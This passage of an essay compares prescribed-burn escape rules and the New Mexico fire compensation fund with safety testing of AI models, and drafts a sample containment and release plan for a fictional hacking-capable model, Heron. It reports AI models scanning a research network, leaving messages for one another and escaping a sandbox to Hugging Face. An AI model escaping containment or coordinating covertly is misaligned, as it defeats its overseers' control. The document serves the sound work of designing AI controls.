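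Congress provided $5.45 billion for people harmed by the 2022 New Mexico fire and had FEMA, the federal disaster agency, pay it out. By 23 June 2026, FEMA had paid $3.51 billion on about 24,500 claims, according to the Los Alamos Daily Post's *FEMA Provides Over $3.5 Billion To Survivors Of Historic Hermit's Peak/Calf Canyon* (2026). That is 64 percent of the fund and an average of about $143,000 per claim. The whole fund would add $109,000 to the cost of each burn if spread over a decade of 50,000 burns. Because FEMA pays the claims, a ranger district doesn't face that cost when it plans its next burn.

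FEMA says it has worked with urgency. Colón (2026), in *Not every loss from the Hermit’s Peak Fire fits on a receipt*, accuses the agency of missing deadlines Congress set and leaving cases unanswered for months. He is a lawyer whose firm represents thousands of claimants, so he has an interest in the dispute. But he fairly points out that one federal agency caused the disaster and another decides what the government owes. KUNM's *New Mexico sues feds over refusing to reimburse state for $61M* (2026) reports on the state's lawsuit over the National Guard's firefighting costs.

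Claimants also disagreed with FEMA about which losses the fund covers. Ten people who had lost their homes and belongings wanted payment for the disruption to their lives as well as for their property. A district judge agreed with them, but the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed that ruling on 17 November in *Dolan v. Federal Emergency Management Agency* (2026). The federal government is immune from claims for money unless Congress clearly gives up that immunity, and the law that created the fund doesn't specifically mention this kind of disruption. The court described the fund as a quick but limited alternative to an ordinary lawsuit, which might pay more but would take much longer.

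The main AI laws punish developers more than they compensate victims. California, New York and the European Union can fine a large developer that breaks their rules, but none of their laws sets up a fund like New Mexico's. If someone else's model broke into a company's systems, the company would probably have to sue under ordinary law. A private developer can't claim the government's immunity, which helps the victim, but the developer could run out of money.

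Courts may decide such cases by analogy. In 1932 Britain's highest court held a manufacturer liable to a customer who fell ill after finding a dead snail in a bottle of ginger beer, because the harm was foreseeable and the customer couldn't have inspected the bottle. A later court extended the principle to a firm whose careless repairs made a lift collapse, but another refused to apply it to a crane that the injured worker had been able to examine. By that reasoning, a company like Hugging Face would have a strong case, because it couldn't examine the model. In US cases over harmful text, the result may depend on whether a court compares a chatbot to a search engine, which has some protection from liability, or to an author.

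Nuclear law, as Hatz describes it, often makes the operator liable, limits total liability and requires insurance or a government guarantee. Making the developer liable would help in cases like Anthropic's, where an outside partner had built the faulty test, because the victim wouldn't have to prove which company made the mistake. The law should also state which losses it covers. Someone whose private data leaks may suffer a great deal and have no receipts, so a fund that followed the New Mexico rule could leave much of the harm uncompensated.

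### A release plan for an invented model

This sample plan is for a fictional model, Heron, and its numbers are starting points for discussion. Heron can find and exploit unknown flaws in common software without human help. Its developer keeps the weights on its own computers and wants to test Heron without safeguards, then give access to 40 organisations, then to 400, and finally to the public behind filters.

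In the table, "strongly supported" means several escapes or reviews support the rule and the same cause of failure exists in AI. "Weakly supported" means the evidence is thin or the cause is only partly the same. "Unsupported" means the fire record contains no evidence for the rule, though AI incidents may still justify it. The ratings apply only to the type of rule, because evidence from fires can't justify a particular number for a model.

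| Element | Rule for Heron | Support from the fire record |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted conditions | The sandbox has no internet access and contains no real passwords. Testers start at most 50 runs at once, each lasting up to 12 hours. After the first 40 organisations, access widens only when maintainers have patched 80% of the serious flaws the developer has reported. | Weakly supported: weather limits draw on long experience of how fire behaves, and developers have nothing comparable for a new model. |
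| Complexity rating | High. A precaution can lower the rating only if someone has tested it in the past seven days. | Strongly supported: planners have often underrated burns, and at Las Dispensas they counted precautions that did not exist. |
| Authorisation and expiry | An executive with no stake in the launch date signs. Approval lasts 24 hours for tests without safeguards and 30 days for each stage of access. It ends at once if the model, its tools or its network change. | Weakly supported: the Forest Service adopted daily approval in 2022, but nobody has shown that it reduces escapes. |
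| Go/no-go questions | Eight questions each day. One "no" stops the work. | Weakly supported: crews rely on this rule, but burns have escaped after a "yes" to every question. |
| Test stage | 300 runs in the hardest conditions testers can devise, five in each of 60 separately built environments. One attempt to leave means failure. | Strongly supported: easy test fires have misled crews, and an easy model test misleads for the same reason. |
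| Monitoring | Software blocks attempts to leave, two security staff watch every shift, and someone searches the logs for 14 days after the last run. | Strongly supported: burns have escaped days after crews thought they were under control. |
| Response time | Staff notice an escape within ten minutes and stop every run within five more. They practise in an unannounced weekly drill. | Strongly supported: contingency crews have arrived too late to stop escapes, and delay also lets AI incidents grow. |
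| Withdrawal trigger | One blocked attempt, or one scan of a forbidden system, pauses the evaluation. Any contact with an outside system stops all work with Heron. After release, a confirmed universal jailbreak returns access to the previous stage within an hour. | Weakly supported: burn rules say when to declare a wildfire, but nobody has compared numerical triggers with a manager's judgement. |
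| Restart conditions | Staff have found the cause, cleared leftover files and passwords, and seen 60 clean reruns of the task that went wrong. Someone from outside the test team signs. | Strongly supported: several burns that looked quiet still held heat, and a quiet model can be equally misleading. |
| Review | An outside team sees every log and publishes its findings within 60 days. Each recommendation has a named owner and a deadline. The team also reviews five tests that went well. | Weakly supported: people say they learn from reviews, but the Gallinas district repeated much of an earlier failure. |
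| Hired attackers | They spend 500 hours attacking the exact model and filters that the public will get, and continue after release. | Unsupported: a burn crew doesn't normally face an opponent. |
| Model weights | The developer does not publish them. | Unsupported: nobody can copy a fire and keep it. |
| Compensation | The developer buys $500 million of insurance before the first test. | Unsupported: Congress created the New Mexico fund after the fire, so it is no test of cover arranged beforehand. |

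The test leader answers the go/no-go questions at the start of each day:

1. Has someone tried every known route out of the sandbox today, and did every attempt fail?
2. Did the monitor catch a planted escape attempt this morning?
3. Are the model, its tools and its network the same as when the executive signed?
4. Does every task have a confirmed solution, or a label showing that testers made it impossible on purpose?
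5. Can Heron end a broken task without a penalty?
6. Do its instructions name the permitted targets and forbid all others?
7. Are two security staff on duty, with authority to stop every run without asking anyone?
8. Have the heads of testing, security and training each agreed in writing to go ahead?

In the hard test, 300 clean runs are weaker evidence than they might seem, because runs in the same environment tend to turn out alike. If the correlation within each group of five is 0.5, the 300 runs provide about as much evidence as 100 independent ones. By the rule of three, a clean result would then rule out only an attempt rate above 3 percent, so Heron would still need a sealed sandbox after passing.

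The test is also demanding. If the runs were independent, a model that tried to leave in only one run in 1,000 would fail the test about 26 percent of the time. A developer might be tempted to repeat the test until the model passes, which would make the result meaningless. After a failure, the developer should change the model or its training before testing again.

The 15-minute limit for noticing and stopping an escape is ambitious too. If harm doubled every hour, it would grow by 19 percent in 15 minutes, but 16-fold in four hours. A developer that can't meet the limit in drills could run fewer tests at once, so that staff have less to watch.

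On 27 June, responders at OpenAI received an alert about a scan of the research network and let the hacking evaluation continue. Heron's rules would have paused it, 11 days before the models began the escape that ended at Hugging Face. Before restarting it, staff would have had to find and clear the messages that the models were leaving for one another.

The patching rule would probably burden the developer most. Maintainers had patched few of the flaws from Anthropic's open-source scan by late May, so a rule like Heron's could have delayed wider access to Mythos Preview by months. The developer could shorten the wait by paying maintainers. It could also ask an outside body for a written waiver if attackers already had an equally good model.

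A good plan might even encourage people to take more risk. Hatz describes Stafford and colleagues' model of technology races, in which spending on safety can increase danger because developers then deploy immature systems sooner. If Heron's developer tested a more dangerous successor a year early because it had the sandbox, the plan could do more harm than good.

### When nobody knows how bad an escape could be

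Land managers can accept a low escape rate partly because even the worst fire ends when it runs out of fuel or the weather changes, and the government can afford to compensate the survivors. GAO reports that the Forest Service plans to burn more, even after the New Mexico fire. A low escape rate is much less reassuring if nobody can say how much harm an AI model could do, and a plan that looks careful could make a reckless test seem responsible.

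The average size of an escaped burn depends heavily on the largest size possible. In GAO's list, each time the size threshold rises tenfold, the number of escapes above it falls to about 40 percent of its previous value, so the number larger than x is roughly proportional to x^−0.4. If this pattern continues up to a largest possible size M, the average size grows roughly in proportion to M^0.6. A tenfold increase in M would then make the average about four times as large, and a hundredfold increase would make it about 16 times as large.

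A developer whose worst case was a hundred times as bad would therefore have to cut its escape rate to a sixteenth to keep the expected harm the same. Without an upper limit on harm, the average harm would be infinite, and no escape rate above zero would be low enough. Extreme cases may dominate less in harm from AI, but there are too few incidents to tell.

Most of these procedures are useful even if one escape in a thousand is too many. Hard tests, quick responses and cautious restarts reduce the expected harm whatever the worst case is. The developer can also make the worst case less severe. A model without internet access or real passwords can do less damage than one with both, and a developer that keeps the weights can still switch the model off.

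This is a good reason to improve the procedures, but it doesn't justify every test. Heron's plan needs one more condition, in the spirit of affirmative safety. Before the first run, the developer should estimate the worst possible loss if the sandbox failed and nobody noticed for two weeks, and convince outside experts that the loss couldn't be larger. Two weeks is plausible, since OpenAI took 12 days to contain its models after they escaped in July.

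Past losses are a poor basis for that estimate. The New Mexico fire was 16 times as large as the worst escape in GAO's list for the preceding decade. The developer would do better to identify which systems Heron could reach and what it could do to them. For the most capable models, that may be impossible. In that case, the developer should make the model less capable or skip the test, just as managers thin a stand with chainsaws when it is too crowded to burn safely.
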